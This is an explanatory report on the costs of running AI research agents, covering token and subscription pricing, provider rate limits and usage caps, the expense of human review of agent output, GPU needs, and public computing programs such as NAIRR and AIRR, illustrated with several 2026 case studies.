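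The agents ran on one machine, mostly using Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers paid for two Claude and two ChatGPT subscriptions at $200 a month each, or $800 a month in total. They did not meter the runs, but a tool that prices usage logs at API rates gave a rough estimate of more than $15,000 for the first four weeks. The subscriptions covered more usage than they normally would because one of the companies repeatedly reset its usage caps during that period.

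For this money, the agents produced material for 45 potential papers in five areas of optimization and physical science, and eight proposals for laboratory experiments in catalysis. Of the potential papers, 22 are complete drafts, nine share a single summary document, and 14 exist only as notes. The output totals about 1,700 pages. Gusev and Bernal Neira judge most of it to be solid research typical of journals in these fields, though a few drafts contain stronger claims, such as a disproof of a published conjecture.

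They have not reviewed most of it. If checking each of the 53 items for correctness, novelty and usefulness takes three working days, the total is

53 × 3 = 159 working days

or more than seven months for one person. The three days are an assumption, and Gusev and Bernal Neira think the true figure is more likely to be higher than lower. A nonprofit with four researchers would need eight weeks in which nobody did anything else, and only if all four knew the fields well enough to judge the work.

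Each of the 53 items cost about $283 to generate at API prices ($15,000 ÷ 53), or about $15 on subscriptions. Checking one item for three eight-hour days costs $1,200 at $50 an hour, or $3,600 at the $150 an hour that METR uses. Checking all 53 would therefore cost between $64,000 and $191,000, which is 4 to 13 times the API value of the model use and 80 to 240 times what the researchers paid.

The share of the papers that will survive review is unknown, so the table tries three values.

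| Share that survives | $50 an hour, API prices | $50 an hour, subscriptions | $150 an hour, API prices | $150 an hour, subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $2,000 | $1,600 | $5,200 | $4,800 |
| 50% | $3,000 | $2,400 | $7,800 | $7,200 |
| 25% | $5,900 | $4,900 | $15,500 | $14,500 |

Subscriptions cut the cost of model use almost 19-fold, but they lower the cost of a usable paper by only 7% at the higher wage and 18% at the lower one. A group that checks its agents' work properly gains much more by reducing the time each check takes or increasing the share of output that passes.

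Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. They have not yet confirmed that the statements proved in Lean match the drafts' claims, and they say their check does not establish how much of the rest is sound. The $15 is therefore the price of a draft that has not been fully checked.

### Whether agents can do the checking

If human review is the main expense, the obvious way to save money is to have agents review one another. Gusev and Bernal Neira take this idea seriously. Agents found and corrected every error the two researchers know of in the corpus, including major ones, before any person had looked. Human review also misses more than people tend to assume. In the controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors and weaknesses that experimenters had planted in manuscripts.

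One of the errors involved a program the agents built to compute guaranteed bounds for optimization problems, along with evidence that a separate checker could verify. They first reported verified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checker had been accepting steps it should have rejected. After the repair, only 188 of the original bounds passed, and a new round of computation brought the number to 203. An earlier round of agent checking had missed the error, so a group that stopped there would have published a false claim.

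Adding agent reviewers helps less than their number suggests, because models trained on similar data tend to miss the same errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to about two independent votes. They reduced the problem by having one company's model check work produced with another company's model, though they don't think this eliminates it.

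They propose having experts check a random sample of what agents have accepted and publishing the error rate. For this corpus, checking ten items would take 30 working days, instead of 159 for all 53. But even if all ten held up, as many as 12 of the 53 could still be bad, at the 95% confidence level, and the group wouldn't know which. Researchers can use a sample to judge how far to trust agent review in general, but anyone who wants to build on a particular theorem still has to check it.

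Correct results may also be worthless. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a project that screened 700 Erdős problems with AI and flagged 212 candidate solutions. People graded 200 of them and found 63 correct but only 13 meaningful, and most of those 13 were rediscoveries. That is more than 15 gradings per meaningful result. If each grading took two hours at $150 an hour, grading alone would cost about $4,600 per meaningful result, however little it cost to run the model.

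### Two rejected papers

The Purdue researchers let their agents choose the problems, so the agents could drop whatever wasn't working, but a research group usually has its own question to answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

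One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behavior, by making small changes to its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. Because neither paper was public, the agents could not look up the answers.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with $3,000 in API credits, plus GPU credits. It had five days, which the researchers extended to six. The agents did all the engineering, including reviewing literature, repairing broken GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

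Neither agent spent half of its API budget. *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) gives the final amounts as $1,130 and $1,235, which match the shares that Kirgis and colleagues report. More money would probably not have helped. The agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them within hours when the results were poor, and spent the rest of the time documenting a negative finding in great detail. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

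Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether their setup was the cause. This agent had the opposite problem. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses. When it began to test a candidate method at scale, it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. Its paper had many of the same faults. A spending limit for each stage, as well as for the whole run, might have prevented at least the shortage at the end.

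The three runs cost about $5,400 in model use and produced no acceptable paper, so the cost per acceptable paper cannot be calculated. The runs give only a loose lower limit on that cost, because three failures in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%. They also covered only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approaches to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development. Still, the reviewers' complaints were basic, such as conclusions that did not follow from the experiments, and a preference for another method would not easily explain those.

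Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, partly because grading took experts days. At $150 an hour, two days of an expert's time cost $2,400, about twice what either Opus 4.8 agent spent.

The agents' own reviews could have saved some of that time. Each agent could send its draft to a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. A group that read only the drafts it accepted would have read neither paper. However, Kirgis and colleagues had no good paper to test the reviewer on, so they can't tell whether it recognizes bad work or rejects everything. If it also rejects good papers, using it as a filter would raise the cost per usable result.

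Both authors said the agents had still produced minor findings of interest. In the persona study, training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not lead to broader bad behavior, which surprised the reviewer. A researcher who treated the $1,130 run as an assistant and read its logs for research ideas might have thought the money well spent.

Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that Opus 4.8 is older than the models behind most of their corpus, and that one model's failure is weak evidence of how the next will perform. Their agents also did a different kind of research, mainly theory, where an agent can test an idea by trying to prove it. The agents in the NeurIPS study had to decide which experiments would convince a skeptical reader, and they did this poorly.

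### Research with a clear specification

Results are easier to buy when the research group can specify exactly what it wants. ScientistTwo, a research pipeline from Google that uses Opus 4.8 for its coding and experiments, works on machine-learning problems that come with a dataset and a scoring program. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, its builders report that it improved on the published method in 86 of 107 problems, at an average cost of about $3,800 per problem on the 33 tasks whose costs they analyzed. If that average holds for all 107, the average cost per improvement was about $4,700. Nine human reviewers rated 33 of its papers as comparable to accepted human papers.

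The same underlying model produced work that one set of reviewers rejected and another found acceptable. But the comparison wasn't controlled, since ScientistTwo had an automatic score to aim for. The evidence also comes mostly from its developers, and Gusev and Bernal Neira found no public release that others could test. Still, the result fits Anthropic's two studies, in which agents also did well on problems with automatic scoring.

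Re-analyzing published research is another well-specified task. In finance, many papers rely on the same natural experiments, such as a pilot program that changed the rules on short selling for some stocks but not others. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used agents to re-examine 324 of these papers. For each one, the agents looked for the original data and code, rebuilt the data if they found none, and tried to reproduce the main estimate. They then listed the paper's analytical choices, such as which companies to include and how to define the outcome, and re-estimated the result under every combination of reasonable alternatives, which is called a multiverse analysis. The median paper had 192 combinations.

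The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. No agent checked its own work, and a script tested the files from each step before the next step began. Gao and Xiao also restricted what the agents could see, so that the agents couldn't choose an analysis based on its result.

Gao and Xiao cite a project in which replication teams spent an average of 13 active days on each article, even with the original data and code. For one person working eight hours a day, that comes to $5,200 at $50 an hour or $15,600 at $150. At the same pace, 324 papers would take one person about 17 working years. An agent pipeline could cost several thousand dollars per paper and still be cheaper than a person, and Gao and Xiao describe such analyses as inexpensive.

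For replications, the success rate is the share of attempts that the agents complete, because a replication is useful whether or not the original finding holds. Of the 283 papers that Gao and Xiao added from citation searches, the agents completed replications of 123. Nearly all the others failed for lack of data, and any money spent on them before that point belongs in the cost of the completed replications. A group can limit this loss by checking that the data exist before it starts the expensive steps.

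The agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates of papers that reported an effect in a definite direction. On average, only 25% of the reasonable alternative analyses gave a statistically significant result in the published direction. A reproduction may fail because the original finding is fragile, because the agents made a mistake that the scripts missed, or because the databases have changed since the authors used them. The agents' success rate was 46 percentage points higher when they could find the authors' own data or code, which happened for only 20 of the 324 papers.

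How much human checking these results need depends on their use. A claim about the whole literature can hold up despite random errors on individual papers, but not if the agents make the same mistake everywhere. Before a group tells an author that a finding doesn't replicate, someone should go through that paper's data and code by hand.

### Famous problems

Gusev and Bernal Neira recount two announcements from the summer of 2026 that give an idea of what the most ambitious results cost. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress related to the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open since 1859. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of a particular function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for about 42% of the nontrivial zeros, and the model raised the figure to more than 66%.

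The model wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics with the help of about sixty subagents. At the $40 per million tokens that Anthropic now charges for output from Claude Fable 5.2, that output would cost $1,240. This figure excludes input and possibly some of the model's reasoning. It also excludes the work of the mathematicians who read and condensed the argument, the reviewers who looked for gaps, and the people who put the proof into Lean.

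In September, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water and air, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The company said about ten thousand agents had worked for 88 hours to produce it. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. The run used about 130 billion output tokens, more than 4,000 times as many as Anthropic reported for the zeros.

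OpenAI has not published a dollar figure. A customer would have paid several million to about ten million dollars at list prices, according to an outside estimate that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite. The range depends on how much input the agents read and how much of it was cached. The estimate is plausible, since 130 billion output tokens alone would cost $5.2 million at the current list price of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's own computing cost was close to $1 million, according to a guess from the same source.

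Both announcements describe runs that worked. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes and not failures. Outsiders therefore have no success rate to put into the formula. If OpenAI had made three runs of this size on different problems and only one had succeeded, the cost per result at list prices would be three times as high. The estimate of up to ten million dollars also excludes the cost of the time of mathematicians, who were still reviewing the 166-page Navier–Stokes report in late September.

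## Subscriptions, rate limits and usage caps

Model providers limit how fast each customer can use tokens and how much it can spend in a month. New accounts start with low limits, so a group with enough money for its agent runs may still be unable to spend it when it wants to. Providers also sell flat monthly subscriptions, which can cost about a tenth as much as metered access for the same work but have their own usage caps.

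### Three kinds of limit

A rate limit caps requests or tokens per minute, which determines how many agents can run at once. When a group exceeds the limit, the provider rejects calls until usage falls. The agents slow down, but they can usually continue within seconds or minutes.

A usage cap limits total use over hours or weeks and applies mainly to subscriptions. Claude's $100 plan has one cap for each five-hour session and another for each week, according to Infobae's *Anthropic cambia el nombre de sus planes Claude Max 5x y 20x* (2026). A group that uses up its weekly cap in two days must wait until the next week. Caps like these slowed Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents at Purdue.

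Metered accounts have a monthly spending limit, which depends on the tier the provider assigns them. Anthropic's *Rate limits* page says that an account at its limit gets only error messages until the first of the next month, unless the customer obtains a higher limit sooner. Retrying doesn't help, so an agent that reached the limit on the third day of a five-day run would stop.

### Limits on metered accounts

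As of 1 December 2026, Anthropic has three standard tiers, Start, Build and Scale, with monthly limits of $500, $1,000 and $200,000. New customers may begin in an evaluation tier with lower limits. Anthropic moves them up as they build a usage history, and they can also ask for an increase.

OpenAI's *Rate limits* page of 24 November lists Build, Launch and Grow tiers. Build has a spending limit of $500 and requires $5 in total credit purchases, Launch has a limit of $5,000 and requires $100, and Grow, the top tier, has a limit of $200,000 and requires $500. In July, Google's tiers had limits of $250, $2,000 and $20,000 or more, and the top tier required $1,000 in payments and a 30-day wait.

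These limits apply to a whole organization or billing account, as Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* states for its monthly cap. A lab that uses its university's account may therefore find that another department has already used up the month's allowance.

Tiers also change quickly. In late September, OpenAI had five paid tiers, and the lowest had a usage limit of $100 a month. Within a month, its page for GPT-6 Astra listed the three new tiers.

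The providers also differ on whether cached input counts toward the rate limit. Anthropic counts uncached input and cache writes but not cache reads, while OpenAI counts cached input in full. Google shows per-minute limits only to account holders and doesn't make clear in its public documentation whether cached input counts. The difference matters for agents because cache reads made up 99% of the input in the 200-call run described earlier.

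### How many agents can run at once

The number of agents that a rate limit allows is

agents at once = tokens allowed per minute ÷ tokens one agent uses per minute

At 30 seconds a call, the 200-call run uses 21.9 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens in 100 minutes, or about 220,000 a minute in total. OpenAI's Build tier allows 1 million tokens a minute on its Astra, Sol and Terra models:

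1,000,000 ÷ 220,000 = 4.5, so four agents

The Grow tier allows 40 million, enough for 181 agents.

Anthropic doesn't count cached reads toward the input limit on its models, so each agent uses only about 2,090 tokens of that limit a minute. A Start account can send 2 million input tokens a minute to Claude Opus 5.5, enough for more than 900 agents. The separate output limit of 400,000 tokens a minute is tighter, allowing 400 agents if each produces 1,000. A Scale account can run 2,000 agents.

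The table compares these numbers with the monthly spending limits, based on the same run, which costs $4.43 an hour on Opus 5.5 and $8.86 an hour on GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Account | Model | Agents at once | Monthly limit | Agent-hours within the monthly limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Start | Claude Opus 5.5 | 400 | $500 | 113 |
| Anthropic, Build | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,000 | $1,000 | 226 |
| Anthropic, Scale | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,000 | $200,000 | 45,200 |
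| OpenAI, Build | GPT-6.2 Astra | 4 | $500 | 56 |
| OpenAI, Launch | GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 | $5,000 | 564 |
| OpenAI, Grow | GPT-6.2 Astra | 181 | $200,000 | 22,600 |

On a new Anthropic account, the spending limit is far more restrictive than the rate limit. Four hundred agents would reach the $500 monthly spending limit in about 17 minutes, and one agent running continuously would reach it in less than five days. Even at the top tier, $200,000 a month pays for only about 62 Opus 5.5 agents running around the clock. A small nonprofit would run out of money long before it reached either limit of a Scale account.

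Rate limits matter more on OpenAI's lower tiers. Each agent averages 220,000 tokens a minute over the run but uses about 419,000 a minute by the end. Four agents that start together on a Build account would exceed the limit just past the halfway point of the run, though staggering their starts would largely avoid this. Peter Steinberger's hundred agents used about 14 million tokens a minute, which only the Grow tier allows.

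An expired cache can cause the same problem on Anthropic's models, because the rewritten context counts toward the limit. If caching failed altogether, a Start account could run nine agents instead of 400.

Both companies also restrict how quickly usage can grow. OpenAI advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens a minute to increase by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, an account needs about two and a half hours to reach 40 million.

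Google also limits spending for some accounts, to $10 in any ten minutes on its lowest paid tier. An agent on Gemini 4 Argon would cost about 72 cents in that time, so at most 13 could run at once.

### Seven research papers on a $200 subscription

*Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami et al., 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of subscription and metered costs. It describes agents that translate mathematics research papers into the proof-checking language Lean, a task called autoformalization.

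The lead agent is a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It delegates the work to subagents so that their failed attempts don't fill its context. The subagents first extract the paper's main theorem and define any concepts that Lean's library lacks. They test each definition by trying to prove well-known facts about it, since a definition that makes such facts unprovable is probably wrong. Four separate checks then compare the Lean statement with the original, two of them after translating the Lean code back into English.

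To formalize the proof, the agents break it into smaller statements and prove each one. They may assume results that the paper cites from earlier work. The researchers instructed the agents to keep working unattended for up to 23 hours.

The researchers ran the system on five papers from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and on two mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI. The agents formalized the main theorems of all seven, but not the algorithms that some of the papers contain. Human experts checked that the statements matched the originals. In the combinatorics paper, the agents found a counterexample to a lemma, which left a gap in the published proof, though the theorem may still be true.

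| Subject of the paper | Cost at API prices | Cached reads (billions of tokens) | Output (millions of tokens) | Unproved assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | $688 | 0.60 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Communication complexity | $1,697 | 1.85 | 9.2 | 0 |
| Mechanism design | $1,240 | 1.35 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Information theory | $2,609 | 2.76 | 11.3 | 2 |
| Learning theory | $4,527 | 5.02 | 16.1 | 3 |
| Discrete geometry | $2,481 | 2.63 | 3.2 | 2 |
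| Graph theory | $438 | 0.49 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Total | $13,681 | 14.70 | 49.7 | |

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues paid about $1,200 for roughly six months of Claude's $200-a-month plan. The same usage would have cost 11.4 times as much through the API. They report that cache traffic made up about 95% of the API cost of the geometry and graph theory runs. For all seven runs, at the prices of Claude Opus 4.8, the main model, cached reads come to about $7,350 and output to $1,240. Most of the remaining $5,000 or so is cache writes.

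The geometry run lasted 219.5 hours and used about 211,000 tokens a minute, including subagents, which is close to the rate of the single agent in the worked example. At API prices it cost $11.30 an hour, so on a metered Start account it would have hit the $500 limit on its second day.

The ratio of 11 is uncertain because duplicate log entries may have inflated it. Claude Code logged many messages from the graph theory run more than once, and without a correction the run's calculated cost would have been $1,141 instead of $438. The researchers describe this correction for that run only. If the other six logs contained as many duplicates and nobody removed them, the true total would be about $5,500, or less than five times what they paid.

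API prices have also fallen since then. At current Opus 5.5 prices, the same tokens would cost about $8,000, almost seven times the subscription cost. Most of the drop in API cost comes from cheaper cached reads.

Other comparisons give different ratios. The same researchers ran their system on 32 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and used about $150 worth of their subscription for work that would have cost $939 at API prices, a ratio of about six. Gusev and Bernal Neira's ratio was about 19, partly because their caps were repeatedly reset.

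### Why flat plans cost less

The model does the same computation either way, and Soltani Moakhar and colleagues attribute the gap to the provider's pricing.

Much of the API bill is for cached reads, which probably cost the provider little because most of the processing is already done. The provider can therefore include billions of cached tokens in a flat plan for far less than their list price.

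Most subscribers probably use much less than their caps allow, and their payments help cover the cost of heavy users. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how usage varies across subscribers. But Geeky Gadgets' *Anthropic Quietly Tightens Claude’s Peak-Hour Session Usage Limits* reports that when Anthropic tightened its session limits in March, it estimated that only about 7% of users would hit a limit they would not have hit before.

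The caps also limit how much the provider can lose on any one subscriber. Businesses that build products on a model need the API however cheap a personal plan is, so the provider can charge them more.

### Who has to use metered access

Some groups can't use a subscription for their main work. A lab with medical records may need data storage terms that a personal plan doesn't offer. A university might not let staff charge personal accounts to a grant.

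Other obstacles are technical. Researchers who compare models from several companies need to run them all in the same agent software, as Bai and colleagues did, and a Claude subscription no longer covers most such software. Parallel agents can also use up a plan quickly. In September, one user on OpenAI's forum reported that a security scan had started so many workers that it used up a new weekly allowance in about 44 minutes.

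A group in this position pays about eleven times more for the same work, according to the autoformalization project's figures. $10,000 buys 50 months of a $200-a-month subscription. If a researcher uses as much as that project did, the same budget lasts a little over four months at the API prices of the time, or about seven and a half months at Opus 5.5 prices.

### Changes to subscription plans in 2026

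In March, Anthropic changed its limits so that subscribers used up their five-hour allowance faster on weekdays from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time. Weekly caps stayed the same. Anthropic advised people with token-heavy background jobs to run them at other times, which is easy enough for an agent that works overnight.

On 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans to power third-party agent tools such as OpenClaw, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Pro $100 tier with 5x usage limits for Codex*. Users of those tools had to pay for API access or extra usage. OpenAI added a $100 plan the same month. eWeek's *OpenAI Courts ‘Vibe Coders’ With New $100 ChatGPT Plan* reports that it allows five times as much usage as the cheaper Plus plan, while the $200 plan allows 20 times as much. The $200 plan therefore gave heavy users twice as much usage per dollar.

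In May, Anthropic announced a plan to meter automated use of Claude separately from interactive use. Tech Times' *Anthropic Ends Subscription Subsidy for Agents June 15* (2026), published before the change was due, reported that from 15 June scripts and programs running Claude without a person present would draw on a monthly credit of $20 to $200 at API prices. Interactive use would keep its existing limits. The plan would have removed the subscription discount from the work that research groups wanted agents to do. GitHub moved its coding assistant, Copilot, to usage billing in June.

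Access to the strongest models tightened in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reports that the end of a bonus usage period on 20 July cut regular limits by a third. Subscribers on the higher plans could then use only half of the reduced allowance on Fable 5. Those on the $20 plan got a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay API prices.

The October changes were more generous. From 7 October, Anthropic gave subscribers to its $100 and $200 plans monthly API credits equal to the plan's price. Soha's *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude* notes that the credits can be used for a group's own agents but not for Claude Code. A group that already spends $200 a month on the API in effect gets the $200 subscription free. The $200 credit would pay for 27 of the 200-call runs on Opus 5.5.

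On 30 October, Anthropic renamed the two plans Max and Ultra and began to remove the five-hour cap for verified Ultra accounts. According to Infobae, the weekly caps remain, at five times the $20 plan's allowance for Max and ten times for Ultra. Prices rise in the same proportion, so Ultra gives no more weekly use per dollar than the $20 plan.

### Whether the discount will last

Tech Times describes flat plans as a subsidy and argues that agents use more computing than these plans can sustain. The changes between March and July fit that view. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 access plans change from July 20* also describes the July change as part of a move from all-you-can-use plans to token-based pricing.

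This argument's weakness is that it compares subscription prices with API prices, which are not the provider's costs. The outside guess about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run put its computing cost at very roughly a tenth to a third of the list price. If the autoformalization project's computing also cost a tenth of list price, Anthropic spent about $1,370 on it and received $1,200, a loss that lighter users could easily cover. If it cost a third, Anthropic lost about $3,400 and could afford few such customers.

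Competition also helps keep the plans in place. Anthropic had intended to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions altogether. In The Decoder's view, it changed course because OpenAI had released a model of similar performance at a third of the cost. Flat plans will probably survive in some form while the companies compete for subscribers. But the restrictions of 2026 fell mostly on automated use, third-party tools and the strongest models, which research groups need most.

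A three-year grant budget has to allow for the possibility that the subscription discount will end. If a researcher used as many tokens each month as the autoformalization project did, a $200-a-month plan would cost $7,200 over three years, and metered access at the current prices of Opus 5.5 would cost about $48,000. If the discount ended after the first year, the total would be about $34,400. A group that had budgeted only $7,200 would then have to cut its agent use by 85% for the last two years.

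It is safest to budget at API prices for essential work and use subscriptions for the rest. A group that relies on subscriptions should pay monthly instead of annually and keep deduplicated token logs so that it can work out what a change of plan would cost. Some academics can get free subscriptions, but the caps still apply.

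## Computing for the experiments agents run

Subscriptions and API accounts cover the model that drives an agent. An agent that trains other models or examines their internals also needs GPUs for its experiments, which a group has to find separately.

Some research experiments need almost no computing power. Software can check a proof on ordinary processors, and re-analyzing a finance paper mostly means running statistics on tables of data. Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, usually needs GPUs even when researchers aren't training anything. They have to run an open-weight model themselves because commercial APIs return text, not the values inside the network.

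### How much of the bill goes to GPUs

GPU rental prices depend on the chip, the provider and the length of the contract. A working assumption is $2 to $4 per GPU-hour until a group has a real quote. Ownership costs suggest this range is reasonable. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, give a purchase price of $30,000 to $40,000 for one of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Spread over four years of continuous use, that is about $1 an hour before electricity, servers and staff. But *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) puts typical use of individually assigned academic machines below 30%, and at 30% the same GPU costs about $3 to $4 per hour of use.

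While an agent and its experiments are both running,

GPU share of the bill = (GPUs in use × price per GPU-hour) ÷ (GPUs in use × price per GPU-hour + token cost per hour)

If tokens cost $4 an hour, as in Anthropic's August study, GPUs account for a third to a half of the cost of running an agent that keeps one GPU busy. With eight GPUs, the share is 80% to 89%, within the range that METR reported for most of its runs.

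The August study's experiments were at the cheap end. About 150 training attempts of half an hour each come to 75 GPU-hours per failure, or $150 to $300. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour cost $960 in tokens, so training was 14% to 24% of the total, excluding any GPUs used for scoring.

### Ten weeks of architecture research

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, describe a run at the other extreme. The two researchers, at University College Dublin, had a single agent design a vision transformer, a type of image classifier. Most vision transformers compare parts of an image with one another, but this one could compare only channels, the features that a network computes across the whole image. The researchers chose this problem partly because the agent could not fall back on well-known recipes.

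The agent read its research log, proposed one change, edited the code, submitted one training job to a shared university cluster and stopped. When the job ended, a script prompted the agent to read the result. The agent kept the change if accuracy had improved and reverted it otherwise. People wrote the research brief, decided when to move to a harder dataset and fixed problems with the setup, but they did not choose the experiments.

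The agent submitted about 150 jobs in ten weeks and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. Roughly 90% of the ten weeks went to training or waiting in the queue. Safdar and Saadeldin did not log tokens systematically, and their figure of "tens of millions" is an estimate based on their budget. The table uses the price of 50 million tokens on Claude Opus 5.5 as an example.

| Item | Amount | Assumed price | Cost |
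|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 2,400 GPU-hours | $2–4 per GPU-hour | $4,800–9,600 |
| Tokens | 50 million | $0.34–5 per million | $17–250 |
| Human oversight | 50–100 hours | $50 an hour | $2,500–5,000 |

The lower token price is the average for the 200-call run with caching. The higher is the price of writing to the cache, which the agent would often have paid because the cached copy usually expires before a training job finishes. The token estimate could easily be too low, since a single 200-call run uses 22 million. But even ten times as many tokens, all at the write price, would cost $2,500, about half the lower figure for GPUs.

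Oversight cost more than the tokens. The researchers spent one to two hours a day watching for failures during active phases, and the figures in the table are calculated as if they did this every working day.

Long runs on ImageNet used most of the GPU-hours but produced only a small gain. Across 18 experiments on this large image dataset, accuracy rose from 77.65% to 77.91%. On CIFAR-10, a much smaller standard set of small images, the agent raised accuracy from 69.7% to 96.6%, and its first change accounted for about 80% of that gain. Gains on a harder dataset are naturally smaller, but with a GPU limit for each stage, a group would at least have to decide whether the next stage is worth the GPU time. Safdar and Saadeldin made such a decision at the end, when they chose not to use another week of GPU time to confirm a gain of 0.26 points.

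The study also shows how easily a group can underestimate its computing needs. About 130 of the jobs ran for at least five minutes, with a median of 2.5 hours. Multiplying the number of jobs by the median gives 325 GPU-hours if each job used one GPU, or 650 if each used two. The agent used nearly four times the higher figure because a few jobs ran for days, the longest for six. An application for computing time should therefore list the long final runs separately. The study covers one run on one problem, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

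### Public computing programs

Many academics could not pay for this from a grant. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no cloud-computing budget. Four GPUs could supply 2,400 GPU-hours in 25 days, but only if nobody else in the lab needed them.

Governments offer free computing time to fill part of this gap. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) connects researchers to federally funded machines and commercial services. ACCESS, a program of the National Science Foundation (NSF), allocates time on NSF-funded systems. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) offers time on two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge.

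The NAIRR terms in the table come from *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a January presentation. The British terms come from *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, by the national research funder UK Research and Innovation, and from the government's *AI open access call*.

| Route | Who can apply | Award | Time to access | Closed-model API use | Source |
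|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR start-up | US-based researchers | One resource for up to 3 months | Review within 2 weeks | Depends on the resource | Dahan and colleagues |
| NAIRR research | US-based researchers | Set case by case, for up to 12 months | Up to 3 months, then 1–3 weeks of setup | Yes, through partner companies | Dahan and colleagues |
| ACCESS | US researchers, with or without a grant | Tiers from first projects to large campaigns | Quick for small requests, competitive review for large ones | No, NSF-funded systems only | Allen and Taufer |
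| AIRR Gateway | UK-based researchers in any sector | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours, for 3 months | About 1 month | No | UKRI |
| AIRR open access | UK-based researchers in priority fields | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours, for 6 or 12 months | At least 5 weeks after the deadline | No | *AI open access call* |

NAIRR is the only one of these programs that can cover both tokens and GPUs. Its model services include OpenAI and Anthropic, and *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a February 2026 guide from UCR Research Computing, lists API credits for both. NAIRR's priorities include interpretability, security and trust in AI, which suits a safety group. ALCF's *NAIRR Program* lists nonprofits as eligible, though individual providers may set narrower rules.

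An older copy of NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives no upper limit on requests, but reviewers can reduce the amount. They expect a calculation in the units of each resource, such as GPU-hours, tokens or dollars. Running a pilot on a start-up award is a good way to get those numbers. The group would then have to submit the full request, so the main project might not begin for about seven months.

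Applicants also cannot count on every commercial partner. In January, the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Nvidia were on pause within NAIRR.

Both American programs are changing. According to Bruch (2026), NSF announced a $35 million, five-year NAIRR operations center in September 2026 to turn the pilot into permanent infrastructure. The center will coordinate providers, run the application portal and support users. The current ACCESS award ends in 2027, so researchers planning a three-year budget shouldn't assume that today's terms will last.

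In the UK, a Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours would cost $20,000 to $40,000 to rent at the assumed prices. That is enough for four projects like the one in Dublin, but the group must use it within three months. The Dublin agent used about 240 GPU-hours a week, which would total only 3,100 in that time, so a group would need to run at least three such agents at once to use the full award. It would also have to pay for their tokens from other funds unless it ran an open-weight model on the allocated GPUs.

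Gateway applications get a light review, but a good one can still be rejected by chance. UKRI sorts applications into three tiers every two weeks, gives priority to new users in the top tier, and uses partial randomization when there isn't enough computing for everyone. It does not automatically reconsider rejected applications. Nonprofits, unlike universities, also face a cap on the value of the computing they receive. For a feasibility study, that value can be at most 70% of a small organization's eligible project costs, so the organization has to fund the other 30% itself.

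The larger open access route closed in July 2026. It had 8 million GPU-hours in total, enough for five maximum-size awards. It prioritized scientific fields such as fusion and medical research, along with AI for scientific discovery, so a study of model deception might not have fit. Winners had to accept usage quotas, and the government could pause their access for urgent national work.

Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists a Rapid Access route that offers small and medium-sized UK-registered organizations up to 20,000 GPU-hours. The *Cloud access call* offered small and medium enterprises up to £400,000 each in cloud credits, but accepted applications for only one week in July.

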